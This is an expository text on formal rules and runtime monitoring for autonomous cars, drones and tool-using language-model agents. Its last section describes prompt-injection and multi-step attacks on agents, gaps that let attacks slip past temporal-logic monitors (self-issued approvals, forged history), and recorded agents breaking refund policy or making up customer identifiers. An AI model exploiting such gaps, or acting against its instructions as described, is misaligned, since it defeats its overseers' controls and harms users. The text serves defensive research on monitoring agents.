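Swerving is the best choice because it violates the first rule less than either alternative does, though it violates the second and third rules more. If the van were not there and the car had only the first two options, both would break the most important rule. Steering slightly would then be better, because an impact at 2 m/s is a smaller violation than one at 4 m/s.

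An STL formula can serve as a rule in a rulebook, as in *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests. A natural measure of violation is 0 if the robustness is positive and the absolute value of the robustness otherwise, so the car in the worked example would violate "the gap is always at least 10 m" by 2 m. Using a rulebook also removes the problem with units, because it compares metres only with metres and speeds only with speeds.

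### Weighted sums and hard constraints

According to Oxford, most autonomous systems multiply each violation by a weight and choose the action with the lowest total. With weights of 10, 8 and 1 for the three rules, braking in lane scores 40, steering slightly 20.5 and swerving 49.5. The car would therefore steer slightly, hitting the pedestrian to avoid the van.

An engineer can raise the first weight to 100, and the car then swerves. But if a slight steer reduced the impact speed with the pedestrian to 0.4 m/s, its weighted sum would be 40.5, and the car would again choose it over the van. With any fixed weights, a large enough violation of a minor rule outweighs a small violation of a major one. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) imitates a strict ranking by progressively shrinking the weights of lower rules relative to those above them. For any two decisions, the weighted sum eventually agrees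 with the ranking, but how small the lower weights must become can depend on the decisions.

*ScenicRules* weights each rule by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In a strict ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the first weight exceeds the sum of the other three. If each rule is either kept or broken, the weighted sum of violations always respects the ranking. It may not if violations are graded, since violating the first rule by half a unit adds as much to the sum as violating the second by one unit.

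Another approach divides the requirements into hard constraints, which the car may never violate, and soft ones, which it may trade against each other. If "do not hit a person" is hard, the car swerves into the van whatever the damage. But when only the first two manoeuvres are available, no action meets the constraint, and the method cannot choose between an impact at 4 m/s and one at 2 m/s. An engineer can allow violations of hard constraints with a very large penalty, but that reintroduces weights.

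A strict ranking also has a weakness, because even a tiny improvement under a higher rule outweighs any amount of damage under a lower one. Suppose one manoeuvre hits the pedestrian at 2.00 m/s, and another hits the pedestrian at 1.99 m/s but also hits the van at 15 m/s. The rulebook ranks the second manoeuvre higher. Weighted sums would avoid this absurd result, so the choice between the methods depends partly on whether the designers intend a priority to be absolute.

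A rulebook may also leave two outcomes unranked. If one is worse for property, the other is worse for animals, and they are otherwise alike, neither is better. The same happens with two rules of equal rank, because under the definition only a better result on a higher-priority rule can offset a worse result on another. Wongpiromsarn notes that designers can always refine a rulebook into a complete ranking that contradicts none of its preferences. Oxford reports a suggestion that regulators set the highest-priority rules and manufacturers add their own below them. That still requires agreement on the highest-priority rules, and in 2023 Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow such ranked rules.

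Priorities also help to judge a car's driving afterwards. In one method described by Mehdipour and colleagues, a car fails only if it could have taken a path that broke only rules of lower priority than those it broke. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child passes, but it would fail if it crossed the line to save time.

The ranking cannot make up for poor rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with their thresholds, such as a limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration. Its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no behaviour can violate, so a car could comply with all 25 rules without ever using its turn signals. Two other rules measure only how closely the car follows the path that a human driver took.

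### Ranking uncertain outcomes

The numbers in the table of manoeuvres apply only when the car knows what each manoeuvre will lead to. Usually it knows at best the probability of each outcome, which may depend on what the car does. Wongpiromsarn points out, for example, that a pedestrian is more likely to cross in front of a car that slows down. The risk-aware version of rulebooks therefore gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold, and counts only the risk above the threshold as a violation.

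Suppose a car can merge onto a highway in two ways, and a rule measures how hard the driver behind has to brake. With plan A, that driver does not brake in 98 of 100 equally likely cases and brakes at 10 m/s² in the other two. With plan B, the driver brakes at 0.3 m/s² every time. The average is 0.2 for plan A and 0.3 for plan B, so plan A does better under a rule based on averages. A common alternative, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases. Over the worst 10%, plan A scores 2 and plan B still scores 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, plan B satisfies the rule and plan A exceeds the threshold by 1.5.

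The threshold also softens the strict ranking, because two plans that both stay below it count as equal under that rule. A car therefore doesn't sacrifice everything else to slightly reduce a risk that is already acceptable. The threshold doesn't help in the example with impacts at 2.00 and 1.99 m/s if both exceed it.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the best plan when the risks come from a simulator. The algorithm describes each plan by a few numbers and divides the possible plans into boxes. If there is a known limit on how fast a risk changes with these numbers, one evaluation at the centre of a box gives an upper and lower limit on the risk of every plan in it, by the same reasoning as for the gap between two measurements. The algorithm takes the rules in order of importance. For each rule, it discards the boxes that cannot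 contain a best plan and splits the others.

If the algorithm has to stop early, it returns the best plan it has found and, for each rule, a bound on how far that plan may be from the best possible. Wongpiromsarn tested it on an artificial problem with a known solution and on a simulated highway merge with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. The bounds are valid only if the assumed rates are correct. These rates may be hard to establish for a simulator with other drivers, because merging slightly later can turn a near miss into a collision.

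## Monitoring a run while it unfolds

A planner compares runs that might happen, but once the car has begun to merge, there is one actual run to judge, and it is still in progress. A monitor is a program that reads the trace of that run as it grows and reports whether a formula is satisfied, violated or undecided. It needs no model of the system, so engineers can use it on software with too many states for a model checker, or on a neural network that nobody knows how to model. But it gives no information about runs that did not happen.

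### Three verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but a monitor only ever has a finite trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by considering every way the run could continue. Let u be the trace so far, and let w stand for any infinite sequence of states that might follow it. The verdict on a formula φ is

- satisfied, if uw satisfies φ for every w;
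- violated, if uw violates φ for every w;
- undecided, otherwise.

The first two verdicts are final, because each new state only narrows the set of possible continuations.

The rule that a robot may not move until an operator approves can be written as ¬movement W approval. If neither movement nor approval occurs in the first state, the verdict is undecided. If approval comes next, the verdict becomes satisfied, since the formula allows anything after that. If the robot moves instead, the verdict becomes violated, and a later approval cannot change it.

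Replacing W with U doesn't change the verdict on any finite trace. The formulas differ only on the run in which nothing ever happens, and no finite trace is enough to identify that run.

### Building the monitor

The monitor's construction uses Büchi automata, the machines that SPIN uses to search for violating runs.

1. Build one automaton that accepts the runs satisfying φ and another that accepts the runs violating it.
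2. From each automaton, delete every state from which it can no longer accept any continuation.
3. While reading the trace, keep track of the states each automaton could be in.
4. Report "violated" if the first automaton has no possible state left, "satisfied" if the second has none left, and "undecided" if both still have one.

For the approval rule, both automata start in a state called wait and stay there while there is neither approval nor movement. On approval, the first automaton goes to a state called free, where it accepts anything, and the second has no transition. If the robot moves without approval, the first has no transition, and the second goes to a state called broken, where it accepts anything.

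| Trace so far | Automaton for φ | Automaton for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | wait | wait | undecided |
| nothing, approval | free | none | satisfied |
| nothing, movement | none | broken | violated |

There are finitely many combinations of possible states, so a program can compute them all in advance and merge those that always lead to the same verdicts, which leaves three here. According to Bauer and colleagues, the resulting monitor is the smallest possible deterministic one and gives each verdict as early as possible.

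The monitor has to treat the formula as a whole, because the verdicts on its parts may not be enough. Before a drone has done anything, F docked and F ¬docked are both undecided, but F docked ∨ F ¬docked is already satisfied because every run satisfies it. F docked ∨ F charged also joins two undecided parts, but it is undecided. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the verdicts cannot be defined step by step from the parts of a formula. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) found a way to do so. Instead of a verdict, they give each part one set of traces that settle it as true and another set that settle it as false. When they combine two such sets with "or", they add every trace whose continuations all end up in one set or the other. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

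A monitor can also do without automata by rewriting the formula after each state into what the rest of the run must satisfy. This technique is known as formula progression. For φ = ¬movement W approval, what remains after a state is

approval ∨ (¬movement ∧ φ),

with the current truth values filled in for the two propositions. If nothing happens, this simplifies to φ. Approval turns it into "true", and movement without approval turns it into "false".

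The simplification affects when the program reaches a verdict as well as how fast it runs. The formula X docked ∨ X ¬docked is true of every run, but a program that simplifies only with the truth values of the current state does not report this until it has read a state. Recognising every such formula can take a lot of computation, and Amjad and colleagues note that the rewritten formula can grow exponentially in bad cases.

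### Formulas that never get a verdict

No finite trace can settle whether G(request → F grant) holds. Any such trace can continue with grants forever, which satisfies the formula, or with requests forever and no grant, which violates it. The minimal monitor therefore has a single state and always outputs "undecided".

Adding a deadline to the requirement lets a monitor detect violations, but not confirm that the requirement is satisfied. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grant that must follow a request within 5 time units, or G(request → F[0,5] grant). If a request comes at time 3 and there has been no grant by time 8, the monitor reports "violated". It can never report "satisfied", because another request may always come. On a run without violations it therefore reports "undecided" forever, which an operator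 has to read as "no violation so far".

A formula is monitorable if observing a run can settle whether it holds, but researchers disagree about how often observation must be able to do so. Amjad and colleagues arrange several definitions in a hierarchy. The table lists three of them from weakest to strictest, each with an example formula that meets it but none of the stricter ones.

| Definition | Condition | Example |
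|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one finite trace has a final verdict | GF docked ∨ X charged |
| Bauer and colleagues | Every finite trace can be extended to one with a final verdict | ¬movement W approval |
| Strong | Every run gets a final verdict after finitely many steps | X charged |

In the first example, the formula is satisfied if the drone is charged in its second state. If it is not, only GF docked remains to be checked, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. The second definition requires that a verdict always remain possible, even if the monitor never reaches one. Every safety property meets this definition, including G ¬collision, which stays undecided on any run without a collision.

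Amara and colleagues separate two tasks that these definitions mix. A formula is violation-monitorable if some monitor catches every violation and raises no false alarms, and satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor does the same for satisfaction. The two approval rules differ in violation-monitorability, even though their verdicts are identical. With W, every violation includes a forbidden movement, so the monitor catches them all. With U, a run without any forbidden movement is still a violation if approval never comes, and no monitor can report it.

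Their result for metric temporal logic lets an engineer establish this from the formula itself. One writes the formula with U as its only temporal operator and counts the negations around each U that has no time limit. If every count is odd, the formula is violation-monitorable, and if every count is even, it is satisfaction-monitorable. Three of the formulas above become

- ¬movement U approval, with no negation around its U, so it is satisfaction-monitorable;
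- ¬(¬approval U (movement ∧ ¬approval)), which is the rule with W and has one negation around its U, so it is violation-monitorable;
- ¬(true U (request ∧ ¬(true U grant))), the request formula, with one negation around the outer U and two around the inner one, so the result does not apply.

With the deadline of 5 time units, the inner U of the request formula no longer counts, and the formula becomes violation-monitorable. The paper also covers a more expressive timed logic and presents an automatic translation from formulas to monitors.

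### When the trace is the whole task

When a robot has finished its delivery and switched itself off, its trace is complete, so it makes little sense to ask about infinite continuations. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) treats the last recorded state as the end of the task. In LTLf, Fφ is true if φ holds at some remaining position of the trace, and Xφ is false in the last state because there is no next state.

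In LTLf, the request formula is either true or false of every finite trace. For example, it is true of "request, grant" and false of "request, grant, request". However, some formulas that differ over infinite traces become equivalent in LTLf. Over an infinite trace in which a drone keeps leaving its dock and returning, GF docked is true and FG docked is false, but in LTLf both mean that the drone is docked in the last state.

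LTLf suits the log of a completed mission. During a mission its answers are provisional, because the answer for the request formula changes with every new request and every grant. Amjad and colleagues describe a four-valued logic, also by Bauer and his co-authors, that makes this explicit. When the three-valued verdict is undecided, the monitor adds the LTLf answer as a presumption. A pending request gives "presumably false" and no pending request gives "presumably true". These verdicts are useful on an operator's display, but "presumably false" would be a poor trigger for an emergency landing, since every pending request would set it off.

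### Monitoring with the last step's values

To evaluate past operators, a monitor needs only the current state and the values it calculated one step earlier. For "since" and "once", the update rules are

- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago;
- Oφ is true now if φ is true now, or if Oφ was true one step ago.

Before the first step, both count as false.

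If the operator can revoke an approval, the robot may move only when there has been an approval and no revocation since. In temporal logic, this is G(movement → (¬revoked S approval)).

| Step | What happens | ¬revoked S approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | false | undecided |
| 1 | approval | true | undecided |
| 2 | movement | true | undecided |
| 3 | revoked | false | undecided |
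| 4 | movement | false | violated |

At step 4 there is no new approval, and the stored value from step 3 is false, so the movement breaks the rule. If the rule used O approval instead of the S formula, it would have allowed this movement. The monitor stores one bit for each past operator, however long the robot has been running.

The same idea works with numbers. In the monitoring language RTLola, a specification defines streams of values calculated from sensor data. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give an example of a counter that adds 1 to its previous value whenever a new altitude reading is above 600.

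### Flight rules in hardware

R2U2 is a monitoring system first designed for NASA's Swift UAS, an all-electric experimental aircraft with a wingspan of 13 feet. Its rules came from NASA and Federal Aviation Administration documents. One of them requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. In R2U2's version of LTL, which adds time limits, this is

G(takeoff → F[0,40](altitude ≥ 600)).

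Rozier (2017) explains in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools* that such a monitor should produce a stream of verdicts, each with the time to which it applies. Suppose the command comes at second 10. If the aircraft reaches 600 feet at second 42, the monitor can report then that the rule held at second 10. If the aircraft is still too low at second 50, the monitor reports a violation for second 10. For a second without a command, the monitor can give its verdict immediately. A planner that uses the verdicts has to allow for a delay of up to 40 seconds.

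Rozier also notes that engineers often cannot add monitoring code to a commercial autopilot, because it is certified or its source is closed. R2U2 avoids this problem by observing from outside the autopilot. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), it ran on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) that was already part of the aircraft, and it read sensor values from the data bus without writing to it.

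Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, used an FPGA for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that can carry 85 kg. They compiled three RTLola specifications into circuits. One detects when the aircraft crosses any of the 12 sides of a geofence, the virtual boundary of its permitted area. The other two check the sensors, with rules such as these:

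- Report a violation if the GPS receiver has sent fewer than 10 updates in the last 3 seconds.
- Give a warning if more than 12 readings in the last 5 seconds came from fewer than 9 satellites.
- Report a violation if the GPS position differs by more than 0.5 m from the position calculated from the accelerometer.

The sensor rules matter because the fence check depends on the estimated position. When the team pushed an aircraft across an enclosed yard by hand, GPS speeds were wrong by up to 1.5 m/s, mostly because the walls reflected the signals. On a reconnaissance flight, the path crossed the geofence several times and came back. The team names poor position estimates as a possible reason, so some crossings may reflect a navigation error that a fence rule alone could not diagnose.

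| Specification | Memory (bytes) | Idle power (W) | Peak power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 357 | 0.149 | 1.871 |
| Checks on single sensors | 599 | 0.156 | 2.085 |
| Comparison of sensors | 430 | 0.150 | 1.911 |

The memory figures are the paper's counts of one-bit storage elements divided by eight. The design software calculates all the values before the flight, which matters as much as their size because a monitor that ran out of memory in the air would fail without warning. For comparison, a Raspberry Pi draws between 2.1 and 6.4 W at peak load, depending on the model, according to the paper.

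### From safety documents to monitors

Sebastian Schirmer, an engineer at DLR, worked on the geofence for superARTIS. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), he asks which rules a complete set of monitors should contain. The standards for crewed aircraft use three levels: single items such as a sensor, systems made of several items, and the whole aircraft. For some drones, European authorities assess the operation instead. A drone that might crash can still be acceptable if it flies only where nobody lives. Schirmer therefore adds a mission level and an operation level.

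| Level | Example of a monitored rule |
|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner produces at least one valid measurement every second |
| System | Acceleration added up over one second matches the change in speed |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |

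The mission rule contains the approval rule's pattern twice, since "not at B until at A" has the same form as "no movement until approval".

In one flight test, a drone had to visit ten waypoints in order. It had to stay within 10 m of the planned path, come within 5 m of each waypoint, and take no more than 30 seconds between waypoints. The monitor found that the drone stayed near the path for the whole mission but reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 m of the last waypoint. A monitor that checked only the path rule would have reported no violation, and it would also report none for a drone that hovered at one point on the path for the whole flight.

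A monitor's rules can be wrong too. Schirmer extended ten existing RTLola-style specifications with statements that their outputs should satisfy, then used an SMT solver to look for inputs that violated those statements. The writers had tested the specifications on logs and in simulation and believed them correct, but the solver found errors in four of them. One of the four was meant to warn of low fuel at 50%, 25% and 10%. It calculated the share of fuel used instead of the share remaining, so a full tank counted as 0% and a nearly empty one as almost 100%.

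Detection is useful only if something acts on it. In the industry standard ASTM F3269-21, a safety monitor checks a component that is hard to certify, such as a neural network. If the component leaves its permitted bounds, the monitor switches control to a simpler recovery function, which might open a parachute. The monitor's rule has to trip early enough for the recovery to work, so detecting a collision when it happens is too late.

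### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make a later violation unavoidable. It uses the set of recoverable states, which the deletion algorithm finds in advance. When a rule depends on history, each state also includes the monitor's memory. For example, while the approval monitor is in its wait state, its shield replaces "move" with "stay".

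Suppose the car on the grid has a gap of 4 cells and a speed of 2, and its software proposes speeding up to 3.

| Speed in the next step | New gap | New state | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | (1, 3) | no |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2) | yes |
| 1 | 3 | (3, 1) | yes |

The shield rejects the proposal and can replace it with 2 or 1. Designers usually prefer the value closest to the one proposed, so the shield picks 2. Without such a preference, a shield could stop the car every time, which is safe but prevents the car from reaching its destination.

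*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a flight test of a related method, in which a filter called Guardrails intervened on the VISTA F-16, a research jet, to enforce two limits at once. Guardrails uses barrier functions and continuous commands, whereas a shield looks up states in a table, and it was not derived from a temporal formula. The rules it enforces are still simple invariants: stay inside a geofence and stay above a minimum altitude.

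In the test, the jet climbed to just under 22,000 feet. The pilot then flew straight at the geofence while descending at about five degrees, aiming to reach the fence and the altitude floor at nearly the same time. About 100 seconds into the test, Guardrails began to override the pilot. It banked the jet to about 60 degrees, away from the fence, and commanded between 1 and 3 g to pull the nose up, which kept the jet above the floor. Turning away from the fence makes it harder to stay above the floor because a banked wing directs part of its lift sideways. At 60 degrees, holding altitude takes 1/cos 60°, or 2 g. A filter that accounted only for the fence could have turned the jet away from it and let it sink through the floor. One such encounter shows that the method can work on a real aircraft, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

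A shield's mathematical guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the surroundings may do, the shield receives the true state, and its chosen action has the effect the model predicts. The car's table assumes that the obstacle stands still. Suppose the obstacle instead rolls one cell towards the car at every step. After the shield chooses speed 2, the gap is 1 cell, not 2. The car then brakes as hard as it can, to speed 1, but the obstacle rolls another cell and they collide, even though the shield followed its table correctly.

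Schirmer found a similar problem in simulations of a cargo gyrocopter, an aircraft whose unpowered rotor turns freely in the airflow. When the gyrocopter crossed its geofence, the monitor cut the engine and set the controls for a slow spiral to the ground. A buffer of 1,200 m beyond the fence was reserved for this descent. In a strong breeze of 12.4 m/s, the wind disturbed the spiral, and some of the simulated aircraft came down outside the buffer. Two fixed-wing designs that descended by parachute stayed within a 400 m buffer. For the gyrocopter, Schirmer suggests either enlarging the buffer, so that the monitor ends the flight earlier, or forbidding flights in such wind.

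## Temporal rules for language-model agents that use tools

The monitors on aircraft read positions, speeds and sensor signals. A language-model agent, such as an office assistant that handles a user's email and files, instead leaves a record of tool requests and their results. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a program that sends an email or deletes a file. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

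A tool call is a request that names a tool and its arguments, as in delete(draft.txt). The trace lists the calls, their results and the user's messages in the order they occur. A temporal rule can refer to any of these events, but not to the model's internal reasoning, which the trace leaves out. A monitor can check the rule after every event, and a shield can check each call before the software carries it out.

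### Binding an approval to an object

Suppose an agent may delete a file only if the user has approved the deletion. This rule depends on earlier events, like the rule for the delivery robot's lid, and a first attempt in LTL has the same form: G(delete → O approve). The proposition delete is true whenever the agent deletes a file, and approve is true whenever the user approves a deletion. In the following trace, the user approves one deletion and the agent deletes two files.

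| Step | Event | G(delete → O approve) | The intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent lists the files | no violation | no violation |
| 1 | The user approves deleting draft.txt | no violation | no violation |
| 2 | The agent deletes draft.txt | no violation | no violation |
| 3 | The agent deletes contract.pdf | no violation | violation |

The LTL formula allows step 3 because O approve is true after an approval for any file. An engineer could give each file its own pair of propositions, but would have to list the files in advance, and the agent may create new ones.

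First-order temporal logic replaces propositions with predicates, which take arguments, and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). In HyperLTL the quantifiers range over runs, but here they range over objects such as files. The LTL formula then becomes

G((∃x delete(x)) → O ∃y approve(y)),

in which x and y may be different files. To bind the approval to the file, the engineer uses one variable for both:

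G ∀x (delete(x) → O approve(x)).

This formula is false at step 3 because nobody has approved contract.pdf. A monitor for the bound formula has to keep a list of approved files, which can grow without limit, whereas a monitor for the unbound formula needs only one bit of memory.

As with the codes for the lid, one approval still covers any number of deletions, including that of a new file with the same name. With P for "in the previous state" and S for "since", the formula

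G ∀x (delete(x) → P(¬delete(x) S approve(x)))

requires a new approval after each deletion. Approvals can also expire. For example, G ∀x (export(x) → O[0,24] consent(x)) allows the agent to export a record only if somebody consented within the last 24 hours.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well rules of this kind detect attacks. It replays runs that other researchers had recorded and published, rather than running any agents itself, and checks them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. Most of the runs come from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. A second collection, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless one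 by one but end in a harmful call.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action. A program assigned tools to types by looking for certain words in the tools' names.

| Type of action | Examples of words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, wipe |
| Switching off a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
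| Committing money | transfer, purchase, send_money |
| Sending data out | share, upload, send_email |
| Changing a device or setting | execute, reboot, install |

A tool counted as an approval if its name contained a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "verify".

The main AgentDojo results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with no other defence in place. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and the rules flagged 1,354 of these successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Across 22 sets of runs from different models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

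AgentDojo has four groups of tasks, and the GPT-4o results differ greatly between them.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In banking, the rules flagged nearly every successful attack, but also 19 of the 24 harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks move money too.

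The rate at which the rules flag harmless runs matters most when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then in 100,000 runs the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 29,000 harmless runs. Only about one flagged run in 420 would contain a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking tool calls.

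A rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself, which a shield could still have blocked.

On STAC, MonPoly flagged the final harmful call in 347 of the 483 chains (71.8%). Two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number. The matching counts are good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas are good rules. Most of the missed chains end in an action outside the five types, such as a calendar change.

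In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes an entry. No rule raised an alarm because the third call counted as an approval, even though STAC contains only attacks. The agent made that call itself, and the tool's name does not show whether a person approved the deletion. The general rules also ignored the calls' arguments, so they would have accepted a confirmation for a different entry.

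The word lists also caused errors. The list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in the tool name invite_user_to_slack. Inviting a colleague to Slack therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful Slack attacks that were flagged from 40.3% to 63.9%.

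### What the recordings leave out

None of the AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so O approve(x) is false at every step for every x. The implication delete(x) → O approve(x) is then true only where delete(x) is false, and the rule becomes

G ∀x ¬delete(x).

A rule that was supposed to allow approved deletions now forbids all deletions. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that on these recordings the five rules only detect risky types of action, and that a list of keywords would have given the same results. The 70.1% and 29.3% figures are therefore not evidence for or against temporal logic.

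Better record-keeping would not have been enough. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so it cannot propose an action and wait for an answer. STAC includes more conversation, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains.

τ-bench, by contrast, is a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. The user explicitly gives permission before the agent makes a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%). Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on τ-bench because it contains no labelled attacks, so they suggest combining its style of conversation with AgentDojo's attacks.

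AgentDojo, STAC and a third collection, R-Judge, have no timestamps either, so the researchers tested time limits on logs they had written themselves. In one log, somebody consents at hour 0 and the agent exports a record at hours 12 and 48. Somebody consents again at hour 50, and the agent exports another record at hour 60. With a limit of 24 hours, MonPoly correctly reported only the export at hour 48. This test shows what the logic can express, but doesn't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

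The recordings do often contain the identity of the person receiving money or data, which makes a more specific rule possible. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The rule

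G ∀x (transfer(x) → O known_payee(x))

distinguishes these runs, because known_payee(x) is true only if x appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data.

The general rule on money, applied by itself, flagged 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and 11 of 25 harmless runs. The payee rule flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 6 of the 25 harmless runs. In a larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 of the general rule's false alarms, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. It could not have added any, because the general rule also flags every transfer that the payee rule flags. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than the paper's tiny p-values. Some false alarms will always remain, because the first payment to a new supplier breaks the payee rule.

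Any such rule also depends on a trustworthy history, because an attacker who can add entries to it can supply the approval or the payee that the rule requires.

### Checking each call before it runs

Agent-C is a system that enforces temporal rules while the agent works. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed it around predicates such as Before and After, which the system translates into first-order logic. For example,

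Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂)

means that the agent may read a file only if it has opened the same file earlier. This is equivalent to G ∀x (read(x) → O open(x)), because each step contains only one call.

Sometimes the trace does not contain enough information to connect two calls. For example, a shop's customer-service agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The identification call returns a customer number, but the lookup call uses an order number. Agent-C therefore lets a rule query the shop's database for the order's owner and compare that owner with the identified customer.

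When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If the solver finds none, Agent-C rejects the call. A three-valued monitor uses the same test to report "violated", but Agent-C applies it before the call has any effect.

Agent-C then has the model generate another call. If it has direct access to the model, it deletes the rejected call from the output and resumes generation from that point. For commercial models behind a web service, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message for the model to read and executes none of the rejected calls.

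After works less well than Before because a rule such as "close every file that you open" is a liveness property. Agent-C therefore checks for required actions that have not been taken when the model tries to end the session. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error, but Agent-C cannot make the model close it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with two existing guardrails, DynaGuard and AgentSpec, and with using no guardrail. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following a policy written in English, and AgentSpec checks the agent's actions against rules written in AgentSpec's own rule language. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model. "Completed" means the agent finished the task and followed the policy throughout.

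| Guardrail | Retail: policy followed | Retail: completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C should reach 100% by design if the formulas match the written policy, because it does not execute a call that fails the check. The completion rates are more informative, because a guardrail could follow the policy perfectly by blocking everything. Agent-C more than doubled the share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. Tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail.

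Stronger models gain less from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of the retail tasks within the policy by itself and 80.5% with Agent-C. Agent-C made a larger difference in 17 further retail scenarios in which the user tries to make the agent break the policy. Without a guardrail, five of the attacks (29.4%) succeeded. In one attempted fraud, Claude tried to send a refund to a different payment method from the original, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, none of the attacks succeeded. Kamath and colleagues did not test DynaGuard or AgentSpec with Claude or with GPT-5, the other commercial model in the study.

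They added a tool called action_confirmed, which records that the user has agreed, so that the rules can refer to an approval. This supplies the event missing from AgentDojo. But the agent calls the tool itself, as with confirm_for_deletion, so the record does not prove that the user agreed.

### What blocking costs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It highlights one that seems to contradict the completion rates above. In that study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

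The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), also used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Its system, Triad-Safety, uses the same language model as a planner that chooses the next step, an actor that writes the tool call, and a verifier that checks the call against the policy. If the verifier rejects a call, it explains why and the actor tries again. The study compared this system with a plain agent and with a version whose verifier does not have the policy, in 2,970 runs in total.

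The study counts a task as a safe success only if the final state of the database is correct and the agent never broke the policy on the way. If an agent reaches the correct final state in 20 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 16 of those 20, its success rate is 20% but its safe success rate is only 4%. In most of the study's unsafe successes, the agent was supposed to establish who the customer was but made up a user identifier and continued.

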